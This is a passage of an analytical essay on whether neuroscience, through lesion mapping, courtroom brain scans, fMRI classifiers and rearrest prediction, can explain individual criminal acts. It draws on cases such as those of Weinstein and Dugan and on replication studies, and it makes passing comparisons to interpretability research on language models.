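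Defenders of the method reply that they already correct for this with a specificity test, which compares lesions that cause the symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms. In the simplified version, this means subtracting one total from the other, which cancels out whatever the two groups share. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Fox and the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their data after the critique and found that their results were still specific to each condition. Siddiqi objected that van den Heuvel's team had not run such tests. Van den Heuvel answered that the tests do not solve the underlying problem, because every map still comes from a single connectome. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who does not use the method, thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

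Váša's view seems reasonable for the crime study. Darby and colleagues compared their lesions with others, so the critique does not simply invalidate their result, but 17 selected cases are a small basis for it. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, published in 2026, compared lesions linked to aggression with 716 lesions that caused other symptoms. It found two networks, one of which closely resembled the earlier crime network, and 25 of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour were in the group with that network. This gives the crime study some support, but the newer study used the same method, so it cannot settle whether the method works.

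None of this affects the causal evidence about the Virginia teacher, because that evidence comes from changes in him and does not depend on any connectome. Even a perfect network map would describe a tendency rather than his particular crime.

### Particular acts and self-control

The tumour hardly changed from one hour to the next, so it cannot by itself explain why the man offended on some occasions and not on others. To explain that, we would need to know what he noticed, wanted and expected at the time, and how the pressure on his cortex affected the way he weighed these things, none of which his MRI scans could show.

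It is also unclear whether he could have stopped himself. Burns described him as "totally unable to control his impulses", and propositioning nurses the day before a sentencing hearing was plainly against his interests. But he hid the pornography during his relapse, which suggests that he could still adjust his behaviour to avoid being caught. Swerdlow said that the man knew he was doing wrong but did not think there was anything the matter with him, "and he didn't stop". It may be impossible to tell from his behaviour whether he could not resist his impulses or merely failed to, and a scan of the tumour does not show which was true.

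Joyal writes that people with acquired pedophilia often still know their acts are wrong, so courts commonly hold them responsible. He argues that their loss of control should count as mitigation. *From Neuroscience to Law* says the Virginia man's brain evidence led to his acquittal, but its own summary of the case mentions a conviction, as does CBS News. The judge's leniency seems to have come after the verdict, when he let the man complete the treatment programme.

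### Correction without a full explanation

Surgeons corrected the man's behaviour twice without answering any of these questions. They did not know whether he had a hidden interest in children, and nobody had traced how a tumour pressing on his cortex led to a particular advance. They needed to know where the tumour was and how to remove it safely. They would presumably have removed an egg-sized tumour even if the patient had never broken the law.

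But the correction depended on an unusual cause, one that was visible on a scan and separate enough from healthy tissue for a surgeon to remove. (Steering a language model by removing one feature similarly depends on the behaviour happening to have a cause that can be found and separated from the rest.) The first operation also worked for only about a year. His doctors did not know how much regrowth would bring the urges back, so they could not have predicted when he would become dangerous again.

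Few offenders have a cause like this. Joyal's 64 cases come from a literature that goes back to the nineteenth century, while Tenbergen and colleagues give an average of 14,600 known cases of child sexual abuse a year in Germany alone. Only about seven of the 64 patients had a tumour as their main diagnosis. Many of the others had dementia, Parkinson's disease or lasting damage from an infection or injury, which surgeons cannot cut out. Cases in which a tumour was removed, grew back and was removed again are rarer still.

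Some cases probably go unnoticed. In *Acquired Pedophilia*, a set of expert guidelines that Swerdlow helped to write, Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues (2023) found only 25 offenders in their search of the literature, but they warn that investigators very seldom examine an offender's brain in depth. Examining more brains would not necessarily reveal many removable causes, though. Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues pooled 20 brain-imaging experiments, comparing 436 men whose pedophilia had no known neurological cause with 449 others, and found no brain difference that was consistent across the studies.

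## Brain scans in two murder cases

Courts rarely get evidence as good as the Virginia teacher's relapse. More often, defence lawyers order a scan after an arrest, the scan shows something unusual, and experts argue about what that has to do with the crime. This happened in the cases of Herbert Weinstein in New York and Brian Dugan in Illinois. Both men admitted killing, so the scans were relevant only to how much a court should blame or punish them.

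### Herbert Weinstein

According to the indictment, Weinstein strangled his wife Barbara in their twelfth-floor Manhattan apartment on 7 January 1991 and threw her body from a window to make her death look like suicide. He was a retired advertising executive in his sixties with no history of crime or violence. *The Admissibility of Brain Scans in Criminal Trials* (Rushing, 2013) reports that Weinstein showed so little emotion about the killing that his lawyers suspected a neurological problem.

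An MRI scan revealed an arachnoid cyst, a sac in one of the membranes that cover the brain. The court's ruling does not describe it as a tumour, although some popular accounts do. The cyst pressed on his left frontal lobe and neighbouring regions. PET scans showed that the squeezed tissue and areas on the opposite side used abnormally little glucose. Doctors at the University of Iowa measured how well his skin conducted electricity while he looked at calm and shocking photographs. His responses resembled those of people with known frontal lobe damage.

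His lawyers planned an insanity defence. Under New York law, they had to argue that a mental disease or defect had left him without substantial capacity to understand what he was doing or that it was wrong. A psychiatrist would testify that brain damage had contributed to this incapacity. The prosecution asked the judge, Richard Carruthers, to keep the PET scans and skin tests out of the trial.

In his 1992 ruling, Carruthers applied a stricter standard to general theories of behaviour than to Weinstein's diagnosis. A psychiatrist could explain a diagnosis with any test that a doctor might reasonably consider, so he allowed the PET scans and, as supporting evidence, the skin tests. But witnesses could mention a theory only if experts generally accepted it. He excluded the theories that arachnoid cysts or low glucose use in the frontal lobes directly cause violence. He also excluded the neurologist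 Antonio Damasio's "somatic marker" theory, according to which past rewards and punishments leave bodily reactions that guide later choices.

The only research offered for the glucose theory was a report on four violent patients, who also had long-standing personality disorders that apparently stemmed from problems such as alcoholism and drug abuse. No research was offered linking cysts to violence. The jury could therefore have heard that Weinstein's brain was abnormal and that a psychiatrist thought he had not understood his act, but not that the abnormality had made him violent.

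Weinstein pleaded guilty to manslaughter on the eve of the trial, so no jury heard this evidence. The court sentenced him to 7 to 21 years in prison. According to Pacific Standard's *A Mind of Crime*, many people took the prosecution's agreement to the plea as a sign that the scans might have persuaded a jury.

A surgeon could have drained Weinstein's cyst, but nobody did. He spent more than twelve years in prison without a violent act, won release at 79 and died two years later. The teacher's behaviour came and went with the tumour, whereas Weinstein did not become violent again even though he still had the cyst. If the prosecution was right that the cyst was congenital, he had also lived with it for more than sixty years before the killing.

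The cyst could still have been a cause. It might have weakened his restraint only enough to matter during an extreme quarrel, and prison kept him away from whatever provoked him. But the cyst cannot be the whole explanation, and nobody had the group data to estimate how much it contributed. Rushing notes that researchers had not compared cyst patients who became violent with those who did not, so R, the factor by which a condition multiplies the rate of killing, was unknown. Twenty years later, doctors still often found such cysts by chance, and no study had directly linked them to violence.

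### Brian Dugan

In February 1983 Dugan abducted, raped and murdered Jeanine Nicarico, a ten-year-old girl from a suburb of Chicago. He was soon in prison for two other murders, but juries convicted two innocent men of murdering Jeanine, and both spent years on death row. Dugan finally pleaded guilty in July 2009. A jury then had to choose between execution and life in prison.

Dugan's lawyers argued that he had psychopathy, a disorder whose signs include antisocial behaviour, impulsivity and a lack of remorse. According to Stanford Law School's *Neuroscience and Sentencing* (2009), they claimed that the disorder made his behaviour harder to control and so made him less culpable. Their main scientific witness was Kent Kiehl, a neuroscientist who had scanned about a thousand prison inmates. Kiehl assessed Dugan with a standard checklist, and Dugan scored 37 out of 40. Most people score about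 4, and a score of 30 counts as psychopathy. Kiehl also had Dugan's brain scanned with fMRI in September 2009.

This may have been the first time anyone had used fMRI in this way in court. Moriarty overlooks the case in stating that American litigants have offered fMRI only for lie detection. The judge, George Bakalis, excluded the coloured images after the prosecution argued that they would confuse or mislead the jury, so the jurors never saw Dugan's scans. Kiehl instead showed them a diagram of a brain, with X's on the parts of the paralimbic system where Dugan had unusually low grey matter density. This system is a network involved in memory and in regulating emotion. The X's therefore represented anatomy rather than brain activity, although most accounts of the case mention only fMRI.

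Kiehl testified that psychopaths do make choices, but that emotion does not inform those choices in the usual way. He did not say that an abnormality had caused the murder. "It's just one piece of evidence that his brain is different," he said, according to ScienceInsider's *fMRI Evidence Used in Murder Sentencing* (2009).

The prosecution answered with Jonathan Brodie, a New York psychiatrist who had also testified for the prosecution in Weinstein's case. Brodie praised the technical quality of the scans but called them irrelevant. He said that using a scan from 2009 as evidence of a thought process in 1983 "could hardly be more silly". The chief prosecutor, Joseph Birkett, argued that jurors would learn nothing new from the images, because everybody knows that psychopaths process information differently.

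The jurors first signed a verdict of ten votes for death and two for life. This would have spared Dugan, because a death sentence had to be unanimous. They then asked for more time, and after another night they all voted for death. Illinois abolished the death penalty in 2011, and his sentence became life imprisonment.

Birkett had a point. Kiehl himself told Pacific Standard, "When your behavior is very different, your brain is different." If that is true, anyone who knew Dugan's record could have predicted that a good enough scan would find a difference in his brain. Many people with psychopathy have also never killed a child. Kiehl estimated that 15 to 20 percent of inmates in minimum- and medium-security prisons have the disorder. Dugan could not explain his crimes either. When he pleaded guilty to the two other murders, he said that it might have been for the sex, but that he did not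 understand why.

### The gap between act and scan

More than 26 years passed between Nicarico's murder and Dugan's scan, and Dugan spent most of them in prison. Weinstein's PET scans came within two years of his wife's death. How much such a delay matters depends on what the scan measures. If Weinstein's cyst was congenital, he certainly had it when he killed her, and a scan ten years later would have been equally good evidence of it.

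Kiehl made a similar argument about Dugan. He conceded that he could not see how Dugan's brain had looked at the time of the crime, but said that younger and older brains looked the same in the inmates he had scanned, which suggested that Dugan's had been abnormal since early childhood. This infers something about an individual from a group, and twenty-four years in prison might have changed Dugan in ways that Kiehl's comparison missed, but the inference is still reasonable for a lasting feature of anatomy. Brodie's objection defeats any claim about what Dugan was thinking, but it is much weaker against Kiehl's claim about a lasting trait. Because a thought lasts for seconds, the objection would have been just as strong if Dugan had been scanned the next morning.

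Scans also record things unrelated to the crime. In 1997 the mafia boss Vincent Gigante offered a PET scan as evidence that dementia had left him unfit to face a court. He was taking several psychotropic drugs at the time. The healthy people in the comparison group took none and were not close to him in age. Brodie, again for the prosecution, said the drugs could have distorted the result. The court admitted the scan but did not rely on it, and found Gigante competent.

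Gigante's scan was at least taken at the right time, because competence to stand trial depends on whether defendants can understand the proceedings and work with their lawyers now. Responsibility is always a question about the past, so Brodie was objecting to the date of Dugan's scan, not to the complexity of his brain. Researchers can avoid this delay by scanning volunteers while they make a choice, but a murder has already happened by the time anyone scans the defendant.

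### Reverse inference

If a scanner had been running when Weinstein killed his wife, it would have shown which regions of his brain were active, but someone would still have had to infer from that activity what he was thinking. This is called reverse inference, and *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) explains why it is risky. Most imaging experiments start with a mental process, such as reading, and find out which regions it activates. Reverse inference goes from the active region to the mental process, which is logically valid only if no other process activates that region. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it rained if someone may have washed a car there.

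Poldrack found the habit throughout his field and admitted to it himself. In one study he cites, researchers scanned rats and saw more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

A reverse inference can still be useful evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let X mean that the mental process took place and Z that the region was active. Then

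P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan, and P(X | Z) is its probability once we know the region was active. P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when the process takes place, and P(Z | not X) is how often the region is active when it does not.

Poldrack tested the common inference that a person is using language when Broca's area, a region on the left side of the frontal lobe, is active. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers and counted how many showed activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide at that location.

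| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Region active** | 166 | 199 |
| **Region not active** | 703 | 2,154 |
| **Share active** | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Most of the comparisons in which the region was active had nothing to do with language. If someone starts with even odds that a task involves language, so that the prior is 0.5, the calculation is

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

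The activity raises the odds that the task involved language from even to about 2.3 to 1. This multiplier is called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value below 3 is weak evidence. The prior odds matter just as much. If the chance that the task involved language were one in ten beforehand, the same activity would raise it to about 20%, and the best guess would still be that it did not.

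Better measurement helps somewhat. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and when he widened it to 40 millimetres, it fell to 1.7. Researchers have since trained computer models on patterns across the brain instead of single regions, and *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* expresses the hope that this will make reverse inference more reliable. The same requirement applies to these patterns, though. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Anxiety can be inferred from the pattern only if it does not also accompany other mental states.

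Nobody could have applied the formula in Weinstein's case. To argue from his PET scan to impulsive violence, an expert would have needed to know how often violent people and peaceful people have low frontal metabolism, and neither figure existed. In Dugan's case the problem was the prior, which is Birkett's objection put in terms of probability. If Dugan's checklist score and history already made psychopathy 99% likely, even strong evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise that only to 99.9%.

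The same formula applies to a feature in a language model. If researchers label a feature "deception", its activity is good evidence of deception only if the feature is rarely active when the model is not being deceptive. Poldrack had to rely on what other laboratories had published, but researchers studying a language model can run it on as many honest and dishonest examples as they like and measure how often the feature is active in each group, provided they can tell which examples are which.

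### What the law asks

Even a complete causal account of Weinstein's act might not have helped him. New York's test concerned what he could understand, and his attempt to disguise the killing as suicide suggests that he knew it was wrong. As with Ruth's injury, a cause alone would not excuse him. If causes alone excused people and every decision has physical causes, nobody would be guilty of anything.

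Stephen Morse has defended this position for decades. He told Pacific Standard that the law presupposes only a general capacity to understand and follow rules, not free will, and that this is not much to ask: "How hard is it to know that you shouldn't kill people." He therefore wants neuroscientists to translate their findings into legal criteria by explaining how a frontal lobe problem leaves someone unable to tell right from wrong or to form an intention. In *New Neuroscience, Old Problems*, Morse (2004) predicted that brain science might change particular doctrines but was unlikely to alter legal doctrine fundamentally unless it radically changed how we see ourselves. He also accepts that very good neuroscience could make decisions in individual cases more accurate.

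In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen concede that existing legal doctrine can, in principle, accommodate any discovery in neuroscience, but they expect neuroscience to change people's moral intuitions. They distinguish retributive punishment, which gives offenders what they deserve, from consequentialist punishment, which aims only at future benefits such as deterrence. The law is largely retributive. Greene and Cohen argue that retribution depends on a demanding idea of free will, even if legal doctrine doesn't officially require it, and that neuroscience will gradually make this idea hard to believe.

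Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet. Scientists select his genes and arrange his upbringing so that he will almost certainly become a criminal, and he does. He is as rational as any other offender, so he is responsible under Morse's test. Greene and Cohen expect most people to feel that he is not responsible, or not fully. Yet nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. They think that as neuroscience reveals the causes of ordinary decisions in more detail, all offenders will begin to look like Mr Puppet, and people will lose interest in retribution.

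The two sides could therefore agree about how a judge should have applied the law to Weinstein in 1992. They disagree about whether rational capacity is enough to make someone deserve punishment. Morse thinks it is, while Greene and Cohen think people accept this only as long as they cannot see the causes of behaviour.

Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, remarks that Greene and Cohen seem to have no way besides the Mr Puppet case to show that people implicitly regard responsibility as incompatible with determinism. Another possible explanation for why we excuse Mr Puppet is that we would rather blame the manipulators who wanted him to commit crimes. Causes shape ordinary offenders too, but nobody designed them to commit crimes, so our sympathy for him may not extend to them.

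Greene and Cohen's prediction is partly empirical, and experiments with imaginary cases offer some evidence about it. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviews studies of mock jurors and reports that brain evidence makes some decisions more lenient, including those about the death penalty. But in a German experiment reported in *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, law students judged an offender with a brain injury less responsible without giving him a shorter sentence. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (Allen, Vold and colleagues, 2019) reports that evidence of a brain disorder led people to choose less prison but more involuntary hospital treatment than evidence of an equivalent psychological disorder.

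Morse can accept all of this, because people may treat a damaged brain as a sign of reduced capacity. For Greene and Cohen to be right, people would have to stop blaming even offenders with normal brains, and these experiments do not test that.

### How often brain evidence appears, and how often it helps

In the best-known count, published in 2015, the legal scholar Nita Farahany found 1,585 American judicial opinions from 2005 to 2012 that mentioned a criminal defendant's use of neuroscientific or genetic evidence. About 250 of them were from 2012. She estimated that such evidence appeared in 5% of murder trials and 25% of death penalty trials that year. Deborah Denno, another legal scholar, examined 553 criminal cases from 1992 to 2012 that included neuroscientific evidence. Two-thirds began as death penalty cases, and 63% involved brain imaging. The prosecution used the evidence against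 the defendant in only 7%.

Brain scans appear mostly in death penalty cases, partly because the sentencing rules allow so much evidence. Law professor Robert Weisberg, quoted by Stanford Law School, says defendants have a constitutional right to offer almost anything that could count as mitigating, so Dugan's jury could hear Kiehl without any proof that the abnormality had caused the murder. Such evidence may occasionally prevent a death sentence. Miguel Carrizalez, convicted of two murders by a California jury, had a bullet lodged in his brain. A court had found him competent despite a PET scan, but when the jury saw the scan again at sentencing, it could not agree on death. Rushing thinks the repeated reminders of his injury may have swayed at least one juror.

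Success rates are harder to find than counts of how often brain evidence is used. The clearest figure comes from appeals in which defendants claimed that their lawyers had represented them badly. Just over half of Denno's cases included such a claim, and about 28% of the claims succeeded, all but one because the lawyer had failed to make proper use of neuroscience. A ten-year study in California found that 4% of such claims succeeded overall. But Aono and colleagues point out that Denno's defendants probably had more reason than most to raise neurological problems, so the difference does not show how much brain evidence helps.

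Both counts also leave out most criminal cases, because few go to trial, fewer reach an appeal, and only some appeals produce a written opinion. Weinstein's plea may have been one of the most valuable results a defendant ever got from a brain scan, but without a verdict, it is unknown whether the scan would have persuaded a jury.

An appeal can succeed without showing that neuroscience explained the crime, because the court only has to find that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable standard and that better work could well have changed the outcome. Jurors may also give brain evidence more weight than it deserves. In experiments that Aono and colleagues describe, people with no training in neuroscience found bad explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant facts about the brain. Pictures seem to add little. An early study found that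 brain images made scientific arguments more convincing, but later and larger studies failed to replicate the result. Dugan's lawyers planned to make the missing images a central issue in his appeal, but the jury had already heard Kiehl describe the findings in words.

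## Scanning people while they decide, and predicting rearrest

Brodie objected that Dugan's scan was taken 26 years too late to show what Dugan was thinking. If timing was the main obstacle, scans taken while people make a choice should do much better, and so should studies that scan offenders and then track what they do.

### Knowing and reckless choices

American criminal law often punishes people more for doing something knowingly than for doing it recklessly. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US jurisdictions follow, a courier acts knowingly if she is sure her suitcase contains drugs, and recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it does. The difference can decide whether a killer is eligible for the death penalty, but in one earlier study people confused the two mental states about 45% of the time.

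Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, used fMRI to scan 40 people while they decided whether to carry an imaginary suitcase through a checkpoint. On each trial the participants saw between one and five suitcases, only one of which held contraband, and they would carry one at random. They therefore knew they would be carrying contraband if there was only one suitcase, but the chance fell to 20% if there were five. They also saw ten tunnels, up to eight of which had guards, and could judge from this how likely a search was. Half of the participants saw the guards first, and the other half saw the suitcases first.

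The researchers then trained a classifier on brain activity from the moment the suitcases appeared, using trials in which the participant agreed to carry one. A scan has far more voxels than an experiment has observations, so an unrestricted model can fit its training data by chance. The researchers used elastic-net regression, which reduces this risk by penalising large weights and setting many weights to zero. They tested the classifier on data not used in training.

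Among participants who saw the guards first, the classifier distinguished cases with one suitcase ("knowing") from cases with five ("reckless") with 71% accuracy. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.789, meaning it would rank a random "knowing" case above a random "reckless" one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1 in 200 models trained on shuffled labels did as well. Among participants who saw the suitcases first, the method failed.

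| Suitcases in the reckless case | Chance of contraband | Accuracy, guards shown first | Accuracy, suitcases shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 32% |
| 3 | 33% | 80% | 35% |
| 4 | 25% | 76% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 32% |

The 55% in the first row was not significantly better than chance. Vilares and colleagues suggest that knowledge may shade into recklessness as the risk rises. This is plausible, but accuracy should then have been highest with five suitcases, and it was highest with three. The accuracy in the last column is also odd because it is below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on held-back data can fall below chance when the sample is small, so this probably doesn't mean that the brain signal was reversed. With 20 people in each group, none of these percentages is very precise.

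### What the classifier detected

Someone who sees a single suitcase knows it holds contraband, whether or not she has seen the guards yet. Both groups had the knowledge that matters in law, but the classifier could identify it in only one, so it was not simply detecting knowledge. Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants may have waited until they had all the information before working out the risks. If so, the classifier may have depended partly on brain activity involved in deciding.

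The classifier's results could also have depended on the number of suitcases on the screen, since the brain areas that predicted recklessness were mainly visual. But the pictures can't fully explain the results, because they were the same in both orders and the classifier worked in only one.

Reverse inference is still a problem here. The researchers warn that the pattern is informative only if we already know the person is in one of the two states. The result also doesn't show that participants' brains used this activity to make the choice, and probes of neural networks have the same limitation.

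The timing of the scans therefore helped, but a court could not reproduce it. Vilares and colleagues do not know whether anyone could classify a state of mind even minutes after it had passed. The classifier also had to learn from examples that the researchers had labelled without brain data, by assuming that a person offered one suitcase knows what is in it. In a real trial, the jury has to decide that kind of fact. The researchers call it "absurd" to suggest reducing the assessment of a defendant's mental state to the classification of brain data.

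### Predicting rearrest

In *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release. Kent Kiehl, Dugan's main scientific witness, was one of the researchers. The men did a go/no-go task, pressing a button when they saw an X but not when they saw a K. Because 84% of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and on average the men wrongly pressed for a quarter of the K's. The researchers compared activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in noticing mistakes, during these errors and during correct presses.

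They followed the men for an average of 34.5 months. Police rearrested 60% of the men in the half with lower cingulate activity and 46% of the other half. After adjusting for age, psychopathy scores, alcohol and drug problems and errors on the task, the researchers found that each one-unit increase in activity roughly halved the rate of rearrest.

Even a halving would not help much with predictions about individuals. If there were 48 men in each half, police rearrested about 29 men with low activity and 22 with high activity. Someone who predicted rearrest for every man in the low half and nobody in the high half would have been right about the 29 rearrested in the low half and the 26 not rearrested in the high half. That is 55 of the 96 men, or 57%. Predicting rearrest for everyone, without the scans, would have been right for 51 men, or 53%, so the scans would have added about four correct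 predictions.

The percentages also limit how much low activity could explain. If it caused the whole difference between the halves, R would be 60/46, or about 1.3. By the formula (R − 1)/R, at least 23% of the rearrested men in the low half would then have avoided rearrest if their activity had not been low. The study cannot establish that low activity caused any of the difference, because nobody changed the men's brain activity.

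Poldrack (2013) pointed out another weakness of the statistical model in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* A model is usually more accurate on the people used to build it than on other people. Aharoni's team had published its data, so Poldrack and the statistician Jeanette Mumford could check for this problem. They divided the men into ten groups, fitted the model to nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated the procedure 100 times with different divisions.

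Poldrack and Mumford scored the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding cingulate activity improved the score to 0.207, and adding age as well improved it to 0.203. Poldrack concluded that the scans contained information about rearrest, but that the gain was "exceedingly small" and that cheaper measures nobody had tested might provide as much. Aharoni's team later published a further analysis reporting "modest to strong" accuracy. Poldrack replied that it still did not test the model on new people the way he and Mumford had.

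The two sides disagreed less about individual predictions than this exchange suggests. Aharoni and colleagues had written that their results, even if replicated, would "remain silent" on whether to use them for predictions about individuals. They also doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk assessments.

### Attempts to replicate the result

*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added EEG recordings and again reported successful predictions. But its 45 participants came from the original 96 men, so this was not an independent test.

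Corey Allen's 2021 dissertation *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, which Aharoni supervised, reports the largest independent test, with 290 men and 248 women. Among the men, cingulate activity did not predict felony rearrest within four years, either overall or for non-violent crimes, where the original effect had been strongest. It was only marginally associated with violent rearrest over a longer period.

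Among the women, the association was reversed. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, reported that women with high activity had more non-violent rearrests. They suggested anxiety and traits of borderline personality disorder as possible reasons, but neither accounted for the result in their data. A parole board that applied the original study's rule to these women would have been more concerned about those less likely to be rearrested. Even with the direction corrected, adding the scans raised the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.701. In 1,000 pairs of one woman who was rearrested and one who was not, the model would rank about 18 more pairs correctly. Allen and colleagues note that a 2021 study of 127 young men, by Zijlmans and colleagues, did not find the original effect either.

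*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, published in May 2026, gives a more optimistic view. It puts the accuracy of current risk assessments at 65–75% and cites studies in which brain measures brought it to 72–82%. Other brain measures may well prove useful, but the link between low cingulate activity and rearrest doesn't appear to have been replicated in any independent sample of men.

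### Scanning the same person twice

A prediction about someone's future depends on a measurement that stays roughly the same from day to day. Researchers test this by scanning people twice and calculating the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than noise or temporary changes. Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 fMRI studies and found an average ICC of 0.397. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports this figure and gives a common scale on which anything below 0.4 is poor.

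To see what this means for one person, imagine dividing people into a low half and a high half by their first scan, as in the rearrest study. If scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation between the two scans is r, the chance that someone in the low half will be there again on the second scan is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The table applies this to the average from Elliott and colleagues and to results from *The YOUth cohort study*, in which adults did an inhibition task twice.

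| Measure | ICC | Chance of landing in the same half again |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting differences between people | 0 | 50% |
| Average fMRI task | 0.397 | 63% |
| Brain activity in the inhibition task | 0.44 to 0.52 | 65% to 67% |
| Behaviour in the inhibition task | 0.85 | 82% |

With an average fMRI task, more than a third of the people labelled "low" would be labelled "high" on a second scan. Aharoni and colleagues agreed that their measure needed evidence of test–retest reliability, but they offered only a calculation that repeatedly resampled the same scans. This tests whether the result depends on a few unusual men, but it can't show whether a second scan of the same man would agree with the first.

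Ahmad Hariri, who led the research with Elliott, told Duke Today (2020) that fMRI is still great for finding which brain structures a task generally involves. Random errors partly cancel out when researchers average over many people, but they remain in one person's result. There may be no simple way to make individual results more reliable. According to *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation*, Elliott and colleagues found that reliability did not differ significantly with the type of task, its length, or the time between scans.

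Low reliability weakens claims about what a person is like more directly than it weakens the suitcase experiment, which tried to identify a temporary state. Reliability alone also doesn't make a measure useful. Button presses are much more consistent than brain activity, but the men's error rates did not predict rearrest either.

### From the signal to brain activity

The same scan can give different results depending on who analyses it. Analysts have to choose how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the image and which statistical threshold to use. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. The teams used different methods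 and reached conflicting answers on several questions. If that can happen with 108 people, a prosecution expert and a defence expert could honestly disagree about whether one defendant's scan shows anything. Researchers are still working out which choices matter most. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides results from 24 typical methods applied to the same 1,080 people, so that others can compare them.

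The meaning of the signal itself is also uncertain. Researchers usually take a rising signal to mean that neurons are working harder, because they assume that blood flow increases by more than the neurons' use of oxygen. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in 40 people by combining ordinary fMRI with MRI measurements of blood flow and oxygen extraction. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This happened in 31% of the voxels with a rising signal and 66% of those with a falling one.

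Blood flow in these voxels changed less than the standard account predicts. When the tissue's need for oxygen changed, it mainly took more or less from the blood it already had. A smaller study of ten people, with matching voxel sizes, again found a mismatch in 40% of voxels. The oxygen figures are estimates from MRI, but *Task-evoked deactivations*, published in May 2026, similarly found that the brain used more glucose during a task even in some regions where the fMRI signal stayed level or fell.

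fMRI still has some value, since oxygen use did increase as expected when averaged over all the voxels with a rising signal. But an expert who points to one spot on a defendant's scan cannot assume that a stronger signal there means more active neurons, or that a weaker signal means less active ones. This matters more for explanation than for prediction, because prediction does not require knowing what the signal measures.

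### Why people carried the suitcase

The suitcase experiment provides good evidence about why people agreed or refused, but this evidence comes from varying the number of guards, not from the brain scans. Participants agreed to carry a suitcase at least 99% of the time when there were no guards, but less than 30% of the time when there were guards in eight of the ten tunnels. Since the researchers controlled the number of guards, this was an intervention, and it shows that the risk of a search caused many of the refusals. This risk was presumably also the participants' reason for refusing.

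The order of the information seems to have influenced participants' choices without being a reason for them. With guards in six tunnels, participants agreed 59% of the time if they had seen the suitcases first and 40% of the time if they had seen the guards first. The risks were identical, and few people would have mentioned the order if asked to explain their choice.

These findings are about tendencies, and the brain data do not make them explanations of single acts. If Ruth had taken the £300 while lying in a scanner, a classifier like this one might have shown, with better than even accuracy, that she knew the money wasn't hers. A scan a year earlier might have slightly improved a forecast of whether police would ever arrest her. Both results would have been the same whether she took the money to pay her rent or to get her manager into trouble.

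## Studying a system whose every part is visible

Every brain study described so far relied on partial data. An fMRI scan measures the combined blood supply of thousands of neurons, and an autopsy shows a brain that has stopped working. If missing data were the main obstacle to explaining behaviour, the same methods should succeed on a system in which researchers can watch every part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a computer chip.

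The chip was the MOS 6507, the processor in an early Atari games console and a near twin of the one in the Apple I. A group called Visual6502 had already removed its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connect. A simulator based on this map can reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as a neuroscientist would treat three behaviours of one animal.

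The researchers already knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A useful method should lead a researcher at least part of the way to this description.

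### Removing transistors and measuring their activity

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start, much as a neurologist looks for what a patient can no longer do after a stroke. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 (11%) stopped only one or two.

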